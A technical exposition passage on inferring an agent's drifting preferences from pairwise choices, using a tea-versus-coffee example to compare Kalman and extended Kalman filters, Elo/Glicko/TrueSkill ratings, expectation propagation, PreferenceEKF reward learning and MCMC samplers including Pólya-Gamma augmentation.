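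All of this assumes that the observer knows the drift variance. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be 0, 0.25 or 1. The probability of tea followed by coffee is 0.167, 0.172 or 0.183 under these values, so after the observer sees those choices over two weeks, the probabilities of the three variances are 32, 33 and 35 percent. The observer has learned almost nothing about how fast tastes change and has to keep running a separate filter for each variance, as in Glickman's method.

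That takes little computation for a single drift variance. But if the utilities of five options can change together, their drift has a covariance matrix with 15 separate entries, and three candidate values for each entry give about 14 million combinations. The problem would remain if the observer received numerical reports instead of choices, because the Kalman filter also requires the drift variance. Duffield and colleagues warn that without accurate estimates of such parameters, the belief about the hidden quantities can be badly wrong, so the observer cannot safely guess them.

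### A short list of possible utility functions

The exact update is easy if the utility function must be one of S known functions. The belief is then a list of S probabilities. To predict, the observer computes

new p_j = p_1·M_1j + p_2·M_2j + … + p_S·M_Sj

for each function j, where M_ij is the probability of moving from function i to function j in a week. To update, the observer multiplies each p_j by the likelihood of the choice and rescales the results to add up to one. This is the *forward algorithm*. Its cost per step is of order S², however long the record.

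Suppose the agent is either a tea lover (d = 1) or a coffee lover (d = −1), with equal probability at the start, and has a 10 percent chance of switching each week. If the agent chooses tea in week 1, the probability that it is a tea lover rises to 0.84. The chance of a switch before week 2 lowers this to 0.77, and a choice of coffee in week 2 lowers it to 0.39. As in the Gaussian model, the later choice counts for more. Unlike in that model, each weekly update takes the same amount of computation, however many weeks have passed.

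With a thousand candidate functions, the predict step takes a million multiplications, which a laptop does in a moment. The forward algorithm becomes impractical when the list of candidates is too long, as with a grid, which has 312.5 million entries for five options. It is therefore most useful when the observer has some reason to think the agent moves among a few recognizable sets of tastes.

### A single peak

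The Gaussian model also has a property that makes it much easier than the missing formulas suggest. For tea in week 1 and coffee in week 2, the logarithm of the posterior density is, apart from a constant,

−d_1²/2 − 2·(d_2 − d_1)² + log Phi(d_1) + log(1 − Phi(d_2)).

The first term comes from the prior and the second from the drift. Each of the four terms is *concave*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. A sum of concave functions is concave, so the posterior is *log-concave*. It therefore has a single peak, and a program that keeps moving uphill cannot get stuck on a lower peak. The peak is at d_1 = 0.05 and d_2 = −0.13, close to the exact means of 0.047 and −0.147.

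The same argument applies to longer records, logistic choices, and utilities that are weighted sums of features. It fails if a neural network with unknown weights computes the utilities, or if the observer infers the drift variance jointly with the utilities. If only one variance is unknown, the observer can still try several candidate values and solve a log-concave problem for each.

Log-concavity helps with learning the whole distribution as well as with finding its peak. Kook and Vempala (2024), in *Sampling and Integration of Logconcave Functions by Algorithmic Diffusion*, credit Applegate and Kannan (1991) with the first algorithm that samples from general log-concave densities in time polynomial in the number of unknowns. Kook and Vempala's method needs roughly n³ evaluations of the density for n suitably scaled unknowns, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a year of weekly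 choices between tea and coffee, n is 52 and n³ is about 140,000. The method can also estimate the integral of the density, which gives the probability of the whole record of choices.

These samplers explore the density in small random steps, so its shape matters. If only a thin neck joined two large regions of high probability, the sampler could stay in one of them for a very long time. Log-concave densities have no very thin necks. Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits conjectured in 1995 that when such a density has the same variance in every direction, the limit on how thin a neck can be doesn't depend on the number of unknowns. Song and Zhang (2026) proved this in *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant*. The best earlier bound that Kook and Vempala cite was weaker only by a logarithmic factor. An observer of tea and coffee doesn't need the new theorem, because the Gaussian prior already guarantees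 such a limit once the observer rescales the unknowns to have unit variance and no correlation under the prior.

Sampling can be impractical when the density is not log-concave. He and Zhang (2025), in *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions*, show that for any algorithm that can look up the density and its slope, some smooth densities require a number of lookups exponential in the number of unknowns. The Gaussian preference model avoids this worst case because its posterior is log-concave.

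When the variances are known, the difficulty is getting an exact answer with a fixed amount of computation per choice. Each week adds an unknown to the history, so an observer who resamples the whole history does more work every time. With a drift variance of 0.25, however, the weight of old evidence shrinks by about 39 percent a week, so evidence from twenty weeks ago has only about 1/20,000 of the weight of evidence from the latest week. An observer could therefore start each calculation twenty weeks back, which would keep the amount of computation constant and lose very little accuracy.

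### The order with the fewest violations

A similar-sounding problem is computationally hard. Suppose the observer ignores utilities and looks for the order of the options that contradicts the fewest observed choices. If the agent chose tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea, every order contradicts at least one choice. With ten options there are about 3.6 million orders to check, and with twenty there are about 2.4 billion billion.

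*Tournament Ranking* (2026) treats this as the problem of ranking players to minimize upsets. That problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for many other problems that have no known one. Alon and, separately, Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo showed that it remains NP-hard even when the data contain a result for every pair. For such data, however, Mathieu and Schudy found a polynomial-time algorithm that gets as close as desired to the minimum number of upsets.

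An observer of everyday choices rarely sees every pair, which makes even rough answers hard to guarantee. For any order, either it or its reverse agrees with at least half of the choices. Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra showed in *Beating the Random Ordering is Hard* that doing noticeably better is hard in general, even when some order agrees with nearly all of the choices. *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (2023) cites a similar result, that no polynomial-time method can keep the number of violations within any constant factor of the minimum. Both results assumed the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, found by one of its models. The two results now need only the standard assumption that P ≠ NP.

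The probit and logistic models avoid this difficulty because a choice that contradicts the utilities lowers the likelihood only slightly when the two options are nearly equal, and more as the gap widens. This makes the log posterior concave. For the cycle of tea, coffee and water, an observer who starts with the same belief about each drink ends up with equal estimates for all three. Suppose instead that the agent has a fixed order of preference and departs from it with the same small probability on every pair, however far apart the options are. If all orders are equally likely beforehand, the most probable order is the one that the fewest choices contradict, and finding it is NP-hard.

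## Approximating the belief by a Gaussian

A mean and a variance do not fully describe the exact belief after a choice, but that belief still has a single peak. The observer can therefore replace it with a Gaussian right after each choice and start the next week from that Gaussian. Raymond, Manoel and Opper (2014), in *Expectation Propagation*, call this *assumed density filtering*. It keeps the work per choice constant, but each replacement introduces an error whose size depends on which Gaussian the observer picks.

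### A parabola for the log likelihood

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a parabola. If the log likelihood were a parabola too, its sum with the log prior would be another parabola, and the posterior would be Gaussian. Szczecinski and Tihon (2021), in *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating*, turn this into a general recipe for rating players. Suppose the predicted belief about d has mean m and variance P, and the agent takes tea. Apart from a constant, the log posterior is

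log Phi(d) − (d − m)²/(2P).

Near m, the first term is approximately

log Phi(m) + g·(d − m) − h·(d − m)²/2,

where g is the slope of the log likelihood at m, and h is the rate at which that slope falls as d increases. For the probit likelihood, g = phi(m)/Phi(m) and h = g·(g + m). Putting the parabola in place of log Phi(d) and completing the square gives a Gaussian with

mean m + P·g/(1 + h·P) and variance P/(1 + h·P).

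If the agent takes coffee, the observer reverses the sign of m, applies the same formulas, and reverses the sign of the new mean.

This is a form of the *extended Kalman filter*, which replaces the curved parts of a model with simpler approximations around the current estimate and then applies the Kalman formulas. The observer ends up with the same belief as if the agent had reported the number m + g/h with a noise variance of 1/h.

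In week 1 of the tea example, m = 0 and P = 1, so g is 0.798 and h is 0.637. The new mean is 0.798/1.637 = 0.488 and the new variance is 1/1.637 = 0.611. The choice of tea has the same effect as a direct report of d = 1.25 with noise variance 1.57. A direct report with noise variance 1 would have been about one and a half times as informative.

The mean moves much less when the observer expected the choice. Suppose m is 2 and P is still 1. The mean rises to 2.05 if the agent takes tea and falls to 0.74 if it takes coffee.

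For week 1, the exact mean is 0.564 and the exact variance is 0.682, so both estimates are too low. The parabola fits the log likelihood at the old mean, but most of the posterior lies to the right of that mean. The observer can expand again around each new estimate until the estimate stops changing. It is then 0.506, the peak of the exact density, with a variance of 0.661. It remains below the exact mean because the density's longer right tail pulls the mean above the peak. Szczecinski and Tihon use only one expansion.

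The recipe works for any likelihood with a concave logarithm. For the logistic likelihood, g = 1 − F(m) and h = F(m)·(1 − F(m)), where F is the logistic function. After one choice of tea, the approximate mean is 0.4, close to the exact 0.41.

### Glicko's variance and Elo's fixed step

When the observer keeps a separate belief for each option, the formulas show how to divide the credit for a choice. Let tea have mean m_tea and variance v_tea, and coffee m_coffee and v_coffee, with the two beliefs independent. Evaluate g and h at m_tea − m_coffee. If the agent takes tea, its mean goes up by

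v_tea·g/(1 + h·(v_tea + v_coffee)),

and the mean for coffee goes down by the same expression with v_coffee in the numerator. The less certain utility therefore moves further. Suppose the agent picks an unfamiliar herbal tea (variance 1) over coffee, which the observer has seen it choose or refuse many times (variance 0.1). If the two means were equal, the logistic version raises the herbal tea by 0.39 and lowers coffee by 0.04.

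Glickman's Glicko system does something very similar. It updates one option at a time and treats uncertainty about the rival as extra noise in the comparison. For tea, in the notation used here, it first computes

r = √(1 + 3·v_coffee/π²) and p = F((m_tea − m_coffee)/r).

The variance of logistic noise is π²/3, so r is the factor by which the rival's uncertainty stretches the noise, and p is approximately the probability that the agent takes tea when its utility equals m_tea. If the agent does take tea, the updated belief has

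mean m_tea + v_tea·g/(1 + h·v_tea) and variance v_tea/(1 + h·v_tea),

with g = (1 − p)/r and h = p·(1 − p)/r². With a variance of 1/2 for each drink, this moves the estimated difference to 0.42, against 0.40 for the extended Kalman step. Szczecinski and Tihon trace the larger step to the denominator, which contains only the option's own variance. In their simulations the two methods predicted almost equally well.

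Arpad Elo's rating system is older and simpler. Elo developed it for chess in 1959, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. In its usual modern form, a choice of tea changes the estimates to

m_tea + K·(1 − p) and m_coffee − K·(1 − p), where p = F(m_tea − m_coffee).

The step K is a constant, and there is no variance to store. Szczecinski and Tihon show that the Kalman update reduces to this rule if one fixes the variance and ignores h, with K taking the place of the variance. This gives a reason for chess federations to lower K as a player gains experience. Duffield and colleagues list steps of 40, 20 and 10 points. The derivation works only for the logistic curve. Elo's original version used the normal curve, for which K·(1 − p) is not proportional to the slope of the log likelihood.

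An observer who used Elo's rule would change the estimated utilities of the herbal tea and the coffee by equal amounts. The rule also ignores gaps in the record, so a choice after a year without choices has the same effect as one after a week. But if the agent compares the same two drinks every week, the variance in the drift model settles near a constant, and a well-chosen K does little harm.

Szczecinski and Tihon simulated this trade-off with 20 players, whose skills drifted while they played random opponents for 100 days. After day 40, five new players replaced old ones. With a large K, Elo's ratings adjusted quickly to the newcomers' skills but predicted results less well later on, and with a small K they adjusted slowly but predicted better later. The filters that tracked each player's variance adjusted quickly and still predicted well later, but Szczecinski and Tihon had reset the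 variances of the players they knew were new. An observer of a person whose tastes suddenly change wouldn't be told when to do this. When Szczecinski and Tihon made the results noisier, the advantage of tracking variances disappeared, so an observer of a very erratic agent might as well use Elo's rule.

### Matching the mean and the variance

With the probit likelihood, the observer can use *moment matching*, which gives a better approximation than a parabola. One choice turns a Gaussian belief into a density whose mean and variance have simple formulas, and moment matching replaces that density with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. *TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2006) uses this idea in a rating system for Microsoft's Xbox Live gaming service.

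The formulas come from the probability that the observer gave to the choice beforehand. If d is normal with mean m and variance P, then d plus the noise has variance 1 + P, and the agent takes tea with probability

Z = Phi(t), where t = m/√(1 + P).

Z is also the integral of the likelihood times the Gaussian belief. Differentiating log Z with respect to m gives (new mean − m)/P, and differentiating again gives (new variance − P)/P². Write V(t) = phi(t)/Phi(t) and W(t) = V(t)·(V(t) + t). After a choice of tea,

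new mean = m + P·V(t)/√(1 + P),

new variance = P·(1 − P·W(t)/(1 + P)).

V and W are the functions that gave g and h in the extended Kalman step, where the observer evaluated them at m as if m were the true utility difference. Here the factor √(1 + P) accounts for the observer's uncertainty about d.

In week 1, t = 0, and the formulas give the exact mean of 0.564 and variance of 0.682, because the belief before the choice was Gaussian. Errors begin in week 2, when the observer starts from an approximate belief.

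| Belief about d | Week 1 mean | Week 1 variance | Week 2 mean | Week 2 variance | Chance of tea in week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.564 | 0.682 | −0.147 | 0.582 | 45.8% |
| Moment matching | 0.564 | 0.682 | −0.155 | 0.610 | 45.5% |
| Extended Kalman, one step | 0.488 | 0.611 | −0.111 | 0.529 | 46.7% |

Moment matching overshoots in week 2 because it discards the shape of the week 1 belief. That belief had a thin left tail, since someone who strongly prefers coffee is unlikely to choose tea. The matching Gaussian has a fatter left tail, so the choice of coffee pulls the mean down too far.

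The error is easier to see without drift. If d is fixed, one choice of tea and one of coffee must cancel exactly, but moment matching gives a mean of −0.011 if tea was chosen first and +0.011 if coffee was. The approximation makes the order of choices matter a little even when tastes are fixed, and Raymond and colleagues regard this dependence on order as the weakness of assumed density filtering.

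Moment matching also picks the Gaussian that minimizes a standard measure of mismatch, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is the average, over the exact density, of the logarithm of the ratio of the exact density to the Gaussian density. Variational inference usually swaps the two densities, so it averages over the approximation instead.

Even so, TrueSkill predicted slightly worse than the extended Kalman filter in Szczecinski and Tihon's simulations, though the difference was small compared with the random variation between runs. They attribute the difference to TrueSkill's larger steps. Their scoring may also have contributed, because they put each estimated difference straight into the choice formula and ignored its variance. With the week 1 estimates and no drift, that method gives tea a probability of 71 percent under moment matching and 69 percent under the extended Kalman step.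 The correct probability is 67 percent, so the extended Kalman step gives the better forecast despite its worse estimate of d. Dividing the mean by √(1 + P) first, as the formula for Z requires, brings the moment matching forecast to 67 percent.

TrueSkill's designers expected skill to change slowly, and its settings for Xbox Live reflect this. In the units of the tea example, the prior variance of a difference between two players is 4, and the drift adds 0.0004 per game. The tea drinker's drift of 0.25 per week is more than 600 times as large. The system processed hundreds of thousands of games a day, and in tests on the game Halo 2 it took at most twice as long to run as Elo's rule.

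TrueSkill can also rate individuals from team results, by assuming that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. An observer could use the same assumption to learn the utilities of single items from choices between shopping baskets. The assumption can fail in both settings. Herbrich and colleagues suspect that it made their matchmaking worse for small teams, which mostly played capture-the-flag, and the utility of a basket with tea and milk may exceed the sum of its items' utilities.

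### Going back over earlier choices

The order of the choices affects moment matching because the observer approximates each one once, with whatever belief happens to be current, and never reconsiders. *Expectation propagation*, which the computer scientist Tom Minka introduced in 2001, removes this defect by revisiting the choices. The observer stores a small Gaussian factor for each choice, which stands in for its likelihood. To revisit a choice, the observer:

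1. divides the current belief by that choice's factor, which leaves the belief that the other choices support;
2. multiplies by the exact likelihood of the choice;
3. matches the mean and variance of the result;
4. works out which new factor would have produced this Gaussian, and stores it.

The observer cycles through the choices until the factors stop changing. Each approximation then takes account of all the other choices, including later ones.

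For tea and coffee without drift, this restores the symmetry. The mean is 0, which is exact, and the variance is 0.451. The exact variance is 0.449, and a single pass of moment matching gives 0.483. With drift, two rounds of revisiting change the week 2 mean from −0.155 to −0.147 and give a week 1 mean of 0.047. Both new means agree with the exact values to three decimals.

The factors are not guaranteed to converge, although Raymond and colleagues report that the algorithm is fast in practice and remarkably accurate for models of this type. The algorithm also loses part of the advantage of the Gaussian approximation, because the observer has to keep the whole record of choices and may have to reprocess all of it after a new choice.

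Rating systems have followed the same path. Graepel, in *TrueSkill Skill Rating System*, describes TrueSkill Through Time as a generalization that tracks players' skills over time. Duffield and colleagues explain its two passes. The first runs forward with moment matching, and the second runs backward with the smoothing formulas of the Kalman filter. In the tea example, the backward pass corrects the mean for week 1 by a fraction of the surprise in week 2:

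0.564 + (0.682/0.932)·(−0.155 − 0.564) = 0.038.

The fraction is the variance after week 1 divided by the predicted variance for week 2. The result is close to the exact value of 0.047, and further sweeps of expectation propagation remove the remaining difference.

Coulom's Whole-History Rating computes the most probable history of all the players' strengths at once, under a dynamic Bradley-Terry model, instead of using the week-by-week approximation. Adding a game takes less than a thousandth of a second, and Coulom reports that the method predicts results better than Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill. The same calculation for the tea drinker would find the single peak of the exact posterior, which does not depend on the order in which the observer processes the choices.

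### A separate belief for each option

For a thousand options, the joint Gaussian has 1,000 means and 500,500 variances and covariances. The *factorial approximation* keeps a separate belief for each option and discards the covariances, which leaves 2,000 numbers. Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill work this way.

It saves computation as well as memory. A choice between tea and coffee changes only the beliefs about those two options, so the computation per update doesn't depend on how many other options exist. Duffield and colleagues point out that the observer can also wait to update the belief about an option until it next appears in a choice, and then add all the drift accumulated since its last update.

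Ignoring correlations between players often loses little accuracy. In Szczecinski and Tihon's simulation, a filter with the full covariance matrix and one with separate variances performed almost identically, because each player met many different opponents and no single correlation mattered much. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (Ebtekar and Liu, 2021) gives a theoretical reason why separate beliefs become accurate as the number of entrants grows. With thousands of entrants, the final ranking reveals each one's performance on the day almost exactly. If skills start out independent and evolve independently, they stay independent once the performances are known.

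One person choosing between two drinks is about as far from this limit as possible, since the choice reveals only the sign of a noisy difference. After the agent takes tea in week 1, the exact variances of the two utilities are 0.42 each, and their covariance is 0.08. The variance of d is therefore 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. An observer who ignores the covariance gets 0.84, which loses half of the reduction in variance from the choice. This observer is too unsure of d, and so reacts too strongly to the coffee in week 2. Moment matching then gives a mean of −0.237, about ten times as far from the exact −0.147 as when the observer tracked d directly.

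The approximation also prevents the observer from generalizing. Suppose the utilities of tea and coffee have a correlation of 0.8 in the prior, because the agent's liking for caffeine affects both. The utility of water is independent of them, and each utility has mean 0 and variance 1/2. The agent chooses water over coffee. With the full covariance, the estimate for tea falls by 0.23, and the probability that the agent would also choose water over tea rises from 50 to 65 percent. With separate beliefs, the estimate for tea doesn't change, and the probability rises to 58 percent only because the estimate for water rises.

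When skills are correlated, one game changes the ratings of players who took no part in it, which Szczecinski and Tihon find slightly counterintuitive. In a model of one person's tastes, the same effect lets an observer learn about a thousand products from a few dozen choices.

A better way to save memory is to describe the utility function by a few unknowns and keep the covariances between those. Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues (2021), in *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison*, do the first part of this for people who tune a hearing aid. The user compares two settings at a time, and the utility of a setting x is

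u(x) = −√(λ_1·(x_1 − θ_1)² + … + λ_D·(x_D − θ_D)²).

Here θ is the user's ideal setting, and each λ measures how much the user minds a departure from it in one of the D controls. The observer has only 2·D numbers to learn, however many settings the device offers. Ignatenko and colleagues process the answers one at a time with an approximate Bayesian update and a probit likelihood. They note that this avoids storing old data and makes it possible to track changing preferences.

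### Filtering a neural network

A formula with an ideal point is too rigid for many purposes. A neural network can represent far more kinds of utility function, but the size of the covariance matrix becomes a problem again. A small network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,096 weights between those layers alone, and the covariance matrix for those weights has more than 8 million distinct entries.

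Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, get around this by letting the network change only along a limited number of directions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, learns a reward model, which is a utility function for the behavior of simulated robots, from comparisons between short stretches of movement. It first trains the network in the ordinary way on eight comparisons and saves 200 snapshots of the weights along the way. A singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in which the snapshots vary, then yields a matrix A. From that point on, the weights are

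θ = A·z + θ*,

where θ* is the last snapshot and z is a list of 200 numbers. An extended Kalman filter maintains a Gaussian belief about z, with all its covariances, and updates it after each comparison.

The filter treats the outcome of a comparison, 1 or 0, as a noisy reading of the probability that the logistic formula predicts. It approximates that probability by a straight line around the current estimate, and recomputes the line five times per comparison. A single such step would agree with the parabola method if the noise variance were p·(1 − p), the true variance of a choice with probability p. Zhou and Biyik instead fix it at 0.07, to allow for mistaken labels. An even choice has a variance of 0.25, so their filter gives nearly even choices too much weight.

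PreferenceEKF was tested on 12 tasks, including simulated walking, handling a pen and finding a way through a maze. In each, the program received 60 further comparisons, with labels computed from a known reward and then partly corrupted. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out comparisons better than three rival methods: an ensemble of separately trained networks, a network with randomly disabled units, and a Gaussian fitted at the peak of the posterior. There was no statistically clear difference between it and a fourth method, which sampled the weights of the network's last layer by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The fourth method took 780 minutes and PreferenceEKF took 12, partly because PreferenceEKF processed each comparison only once. Choosing the most informative comparisons gave no statistically clear advantage over choosing them at random.

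The transition model in Zhou and Biyik's filter adds a variance of 0.0001 to every component of z after each comparison. They use it to keep the filter from fitting the data it has already seen too closely, not to represent changing preferences. Their simulated annotators had fixed preferences. Over 60 comparisons the additions total 0.006, less than a tenth of the prior variance of 0.07. Values much larger than 0.0001 stopped the model from learning at all, and much smaller ones made the calculation numerically unstable.

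Zhou and Biyik suggest that the method could adapt to changing conditions, but the fixed matrix A would limit this. Its 200 directions are set at the start from eight comparisons, so the filter cannot follow a change of taste that moves the weights outside their span. They found that random directions work about as well when there are enough of them, and these do not depend on the agent's earliest preferences. The Gaussian also restricts the belief to a single peak. When the labels came from a crowd with different preferences, neither PreferenceEKF nor any of the methods it was compared with predicted them well. Zhou and Biyik propose particle filters for such cases, because a cloud of samples can have several peaks, but they expect these to be slower.

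## Sampling from the posterior: Markov chains and particle filters

The observer can represent the belief by a large number of possible utility functions sampled from the posterior, instead of fitting a Gaussian. The samples are dense where the posterior probability is high, so the observer can estimate probabilities by counting them. For example, the probability that the agent prefers tea is roughly the fraction of samples in which d is positive. With 10,000 independent samples, the standard error of that fraction is at most half a percentage point.

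*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) produces a chain of samples, each made by a random change to the one before. The rules for these changes make the chain visit each region, in the long run, in proportion to its posterior probability. The oldest rule is the Metropolis algorithm of 1953. For example, a chain sampling the posterior after tea in week 1 might be at d = 0.5 when the algorithm proposes a random step to d = 1. The posterior density at 1 is 84 percent of the density at 0.5, so the chain moves with probability 84 percent and otherwise stays at 0.5. It always accepts a step to a higher density. The algorithm uses only the ratio of the two densities, so the observer never has to compute the denominator in Bayes' rule.

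This works well for one unknown. A year of weekly choices has 52 unknowns, and randomly changing all of them at once nearly always produces an improbable path. *Efficient Data Augmentation in Dynamic Models for Binary and Count Data* (Windle, Carvalho and colleagues, 2013) explains that the chain rejects most proposals when the observer changes long stretches of the path together, and that changing short stretches one after another gets more proposals accepted but makes each sample closely resemble the last.

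### Filling in the missing reports

The Kalman filter would give an exact answer if the agent reported x_t, the noisy utility difference behind each choice. In 1993, James Albert and Siddhartha Chib proposed sampling these unseen values along with the utilities, a method called *data augmentation*. This adds unknowns but makes each step easy, because the sampler can alternate between two standard distributions. *Bayesian conjugacy in probit, tobit, multinomial probit and extensions*, a 2022 review, derives the same sampler from the exact posterior.

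For the tea drinker, one round of the sampler goes as follows:

1. For each week, draw x_t from a normal distribution with mean d_t and variance 1, keeping only positive values if the agent took tea and only negative ones if it took coffee.
2. Treat the x's as reports, and draw a new path of utilities d_1, d_2, … given all of them.

The second step uses *forward filtering and backward sampling*, which two groups published in 1994. The forward pass is the ordinary Kalman filter, and it gives a mean m_t and a variance P_t for each week. The sampler then draws the last week's d from its filtering distribution and works backward. If q is the drift variance and the sampler has already drawn d_{t+1}, it draws d_t from a normal distribution with

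mean m_t + (P_t/(P_t + q))·(d_{t+1} − m_t) and variance P_t·q/(P_t + q).

Suppose the first step produces x_1 = 1.2 and x_2 = −0.5. The forward pass then gives d_1 a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.5, and d_2 a mean of 0.13 and a variance of 0.43. If the sampler draws d_2 = 0.3, it next draws d_1 from a normal distribution with mean 0.4 and variance 0.17. The pair (d_1, d_2) is one sample of the whole path, and the next round starts from it. Over many rounds, the average of the d_2 draws approaches the exact posterior mean of −0.147.

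Drawing the utilities one week at a time would also be valid, but slow. If the drift variance were 0.01 and every x in a long record were known, the utility difference in a given week would have a posterior standard deviation of about 0.22. Fixing the neighboring weeks as well would reduce this to 0.07, so the sampler could move each week's value only a little at a time. The backward pass draws the whole path together, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the record.

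### Learning the drift variance in the same loop

A sampled path also shows how much the utilities moved from week to week, so the sampler can draw the drift variance given the path in a third step. An inverse gamma prior with shape a and scale b is conjugate. If a path has T − 1 weekly changes, the new shape is a + (T − 1)/2, and the new scale is b plus half the sum of the squared changes.

With a = 3 and b = 0.5, the prior mean of the drift variance is 0.25. If the squared changes along a 52-week path add up to 12.75, the sampler draws the drift variance from a distribution with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.05. This distribution changes with the path in each round, so the samples of the drift variance also reflect uncertainty about the path.

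The same step works for utilities that change together. The sampler draws the whole covariance matrix of their drift at once, by drawing its inverse from a Wishart distribution, so the observer doesn't need a separate filter for every candidate matrix.

This method is convenient but slow. A path with small changes leads to a small drift variance, which leads to another path with small changes. In the example, the drift variance can move by only about a fifth per round, but its plausible range after a year of choices is usually much wider than that. The observer may need many thousands of rounds to cover that range.

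### Logistic choices

The probit sampler relies on normal noise. If the noise is logistic, the belief about d given the x's is not Gaussian, and the Kalman pass no longer applies. One earlier remedy approximated the logistic noise by a mixture of ten normal distributions. Polson, Scott and Windle (2012), in *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Pólya-Gamma latent variables*, found an exact one. They wrote the probability of choosing tea as

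1/(1 + exp(−d)) = ½·exp(d/2)·∫ exp(−ω·d²/2)·p(ω) dω,

where ω is a positive random number and p is the density of what they named the Pólya-Gamma distribution. For any fixed ω, the exponent is a parabola in d. A choice of tea then has the same effect as a report of 1/(2ω) with noise variance 1/ω, and a choice of coffee has the effect of a report of −1/(2ω).

In every round, the sampler draws a new ω for each choice given the current d, then updates the utilities using the reports that correspond to these draws. At d = 0 the average ω is 0.25, which corresponds to a report of 2 with noise variance 4. The extended Kalman filter would use the same report if its mean were 0. The filter's use of a single report leaves an approximation error, while the sampler averages over all values of ω and reaches the exact logistic posterior in the long run.

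Drawing ω takes little compute, even though ω is defined as an infinite sum of gamma variables. Polson and colleagues generate candidates from simpler distributions and accept more than 99.9 percent of them. Windle and colleagues applied the method to weights that change over time, using forward filtering and backward sampling to draw the path of the weights.

### When the chain moves slowly

Successive samples are correlated, so 10,000 of them carry less information than 10,000 independent ones. The loss depends on how fast the chain *mixes*, meaning how quickly its samples become nearly independent of earlier ones. Chains that use data augmentation mix slowly when nearly all the choices go the same way.

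Suppose d is fixed and the agent has taken tea for a hundred weeks in a row. The posterior for d has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.43, which is wide because the observer can't easily tell a strong preference from a very strong one. Given the hundred x's, the standard deviation of d is only 0.1. The sampler drew those x's around the previous value of d, so the new value can't be far from it, and the correlation between consecutive values is about 0.95. If the agent had taken tea fifty times and coffee fifty times, the correlation would be about 0.36.

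Ascolani and Zanella (2025), in *Mixing times of data-augmentation Gibbs samplers for high-dimensional probit regression*, prove a general limit. The sampler needs at most

(2 + λ)·log(D/ε)

rounds, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the starting distribution from the posterior, ε is the divergence the observer will tolerate, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the prior covariance matrix of the utility differences, with one entry for each choice. For a fixed d with prior variance 1, λ is simply the number of choices. With the drift of the tea example, a year of choices raises it from 52 to about 310. This is a worst case over all possible records, but one-sided records come close to it when d is fixed.

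Their simulations estimated how many rounds the sampler needed in models with a constant term and about one further feature for every three observations. For 150, 300 and 600 observations, the estimates were 160, 302 and 591 rounds when all outcomes were the same, but 27, 13 and 17 when the outcomes came from the model itself.

*MCMC for Imbalanced Categorical Data* (2016) had already warned against using data augmentation on large, one-sided data sets, after Metropolis methods without it did much better on advertising data. Ascolani and Zanella keep the augmentation but add a Metropolis step that moves the constant term while ignoring the x's, which removed the slowdown in their simulations. *Ultimate Pólya Gamma Samplers* (2020) instead changes the augmentation itself. Studies of everyday choices need such fixes because many people buy the same brand nearly every time.

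### Eight years of household purchases

Lachaab, Ansari and colleagues (2006) applied these methods to real choices in *Modeling preference evolution in discrete choice models*. Their data covered 5,781 purchases of one household product by 300 households in a Midwestern US city over 91 months. The product came in four brands, and the data provider kept the product's identity confidential.

The average household bought the product only 19 times in eight years, too few to follow each household's tastes separately. Lachaab and colleagues therefore gave each household five weights, each the sum of a population average that changes from month to month and a personal deviation that never changes. Three of the weights measure how much the household likes the first three brands relative to the fourth, and the other two apply to price and promotional discounts. In each round, the sampler drew three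 noisy utility differences for every purchase, then the households' deviations, the path of the averages and the covariance matrices. They ran the sampler for 150,000 rounds per model and discarded the first 50,000.

They compared models by the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that a model gives to all the observed choices once the utilities are averaged out.

| Model | Log marginal likelihood |
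|---|---|
| Same fixed weights for all households | −7,314 |
| Weights change over time, same for all households | −6,635 |
| Weights differ between households, no change | −4,839 |
| Weights differ between households and follow a random walk | −4,529 |

Differences between households mattered most, but allowing for change over time improved on the best fixed model by another 310 units. It was harder to tell what form the change took. A model with each month's averages independent of the last month's scored −4,613, and a more general model that includes the random walk as a special case scored −4,560. These smaller gaps call for some caution, because the usual version of the estimate behind them depends heavily on the few samples that fit worst.

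The clearest trend was in the price weight, which moved from about −0.05 to −0.18 for each cent per ounce. A household that liked the first and fourth brands equally, and had only those two to choose from, would have chosen the one that was a cent per ounce cheaper 52 percent of the time at the start and 57 percent at the end. The average price was five cents per ounce. Lachaab and colleagues suggest that frequent promotions may have lowered the price people expected to pay. The models with fixed weights did not capture the trend, and their estimates of how strongly sales respond to price stayed roughly constant.

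In the study, the average preference for the first brand over the fourth had a drift variance of 0.04 per month, in units where the noise has variance 1. The tea drinker's tastes change about 27 times as fast. A population average should move more slowly than one person's tastes, since individual changes partly cancel. The model can't detect those individual changes because it assumes that every household shifts by the same amount in the same direction, which the researchers admit may be unrealistic.

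### Rankings that change

MCMC also works without utilities. Asfaw, Vitelli and colleagues (2016), in *Time Varying Rankings with the Bayesian Mallows Model*, assume that there is a hidden ranking of n items in each period. Their measure of distance between two rankings adds up how many places each item moves, so swapping the top two items gives a distance of 2. The transition model is

P(new ranking given old ranking) ∝ exp(−β·distance/n),

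where a larger β means slower change. With three drinks and β = 3, a swap of the top two is 0.14 times as likely as no change. A second formula of the same kind gives the probability of each observed ranking.

The model was tested on 18 students at an Italian high school, who took 25 mathematics tests over four years. The students are treated as the options, and each test ranks them. Eighteen items have about 6.4 million billion possible rankings, far too many for the forward algorithm. The sampler instead proposes a small change to a ranking and accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis rule.

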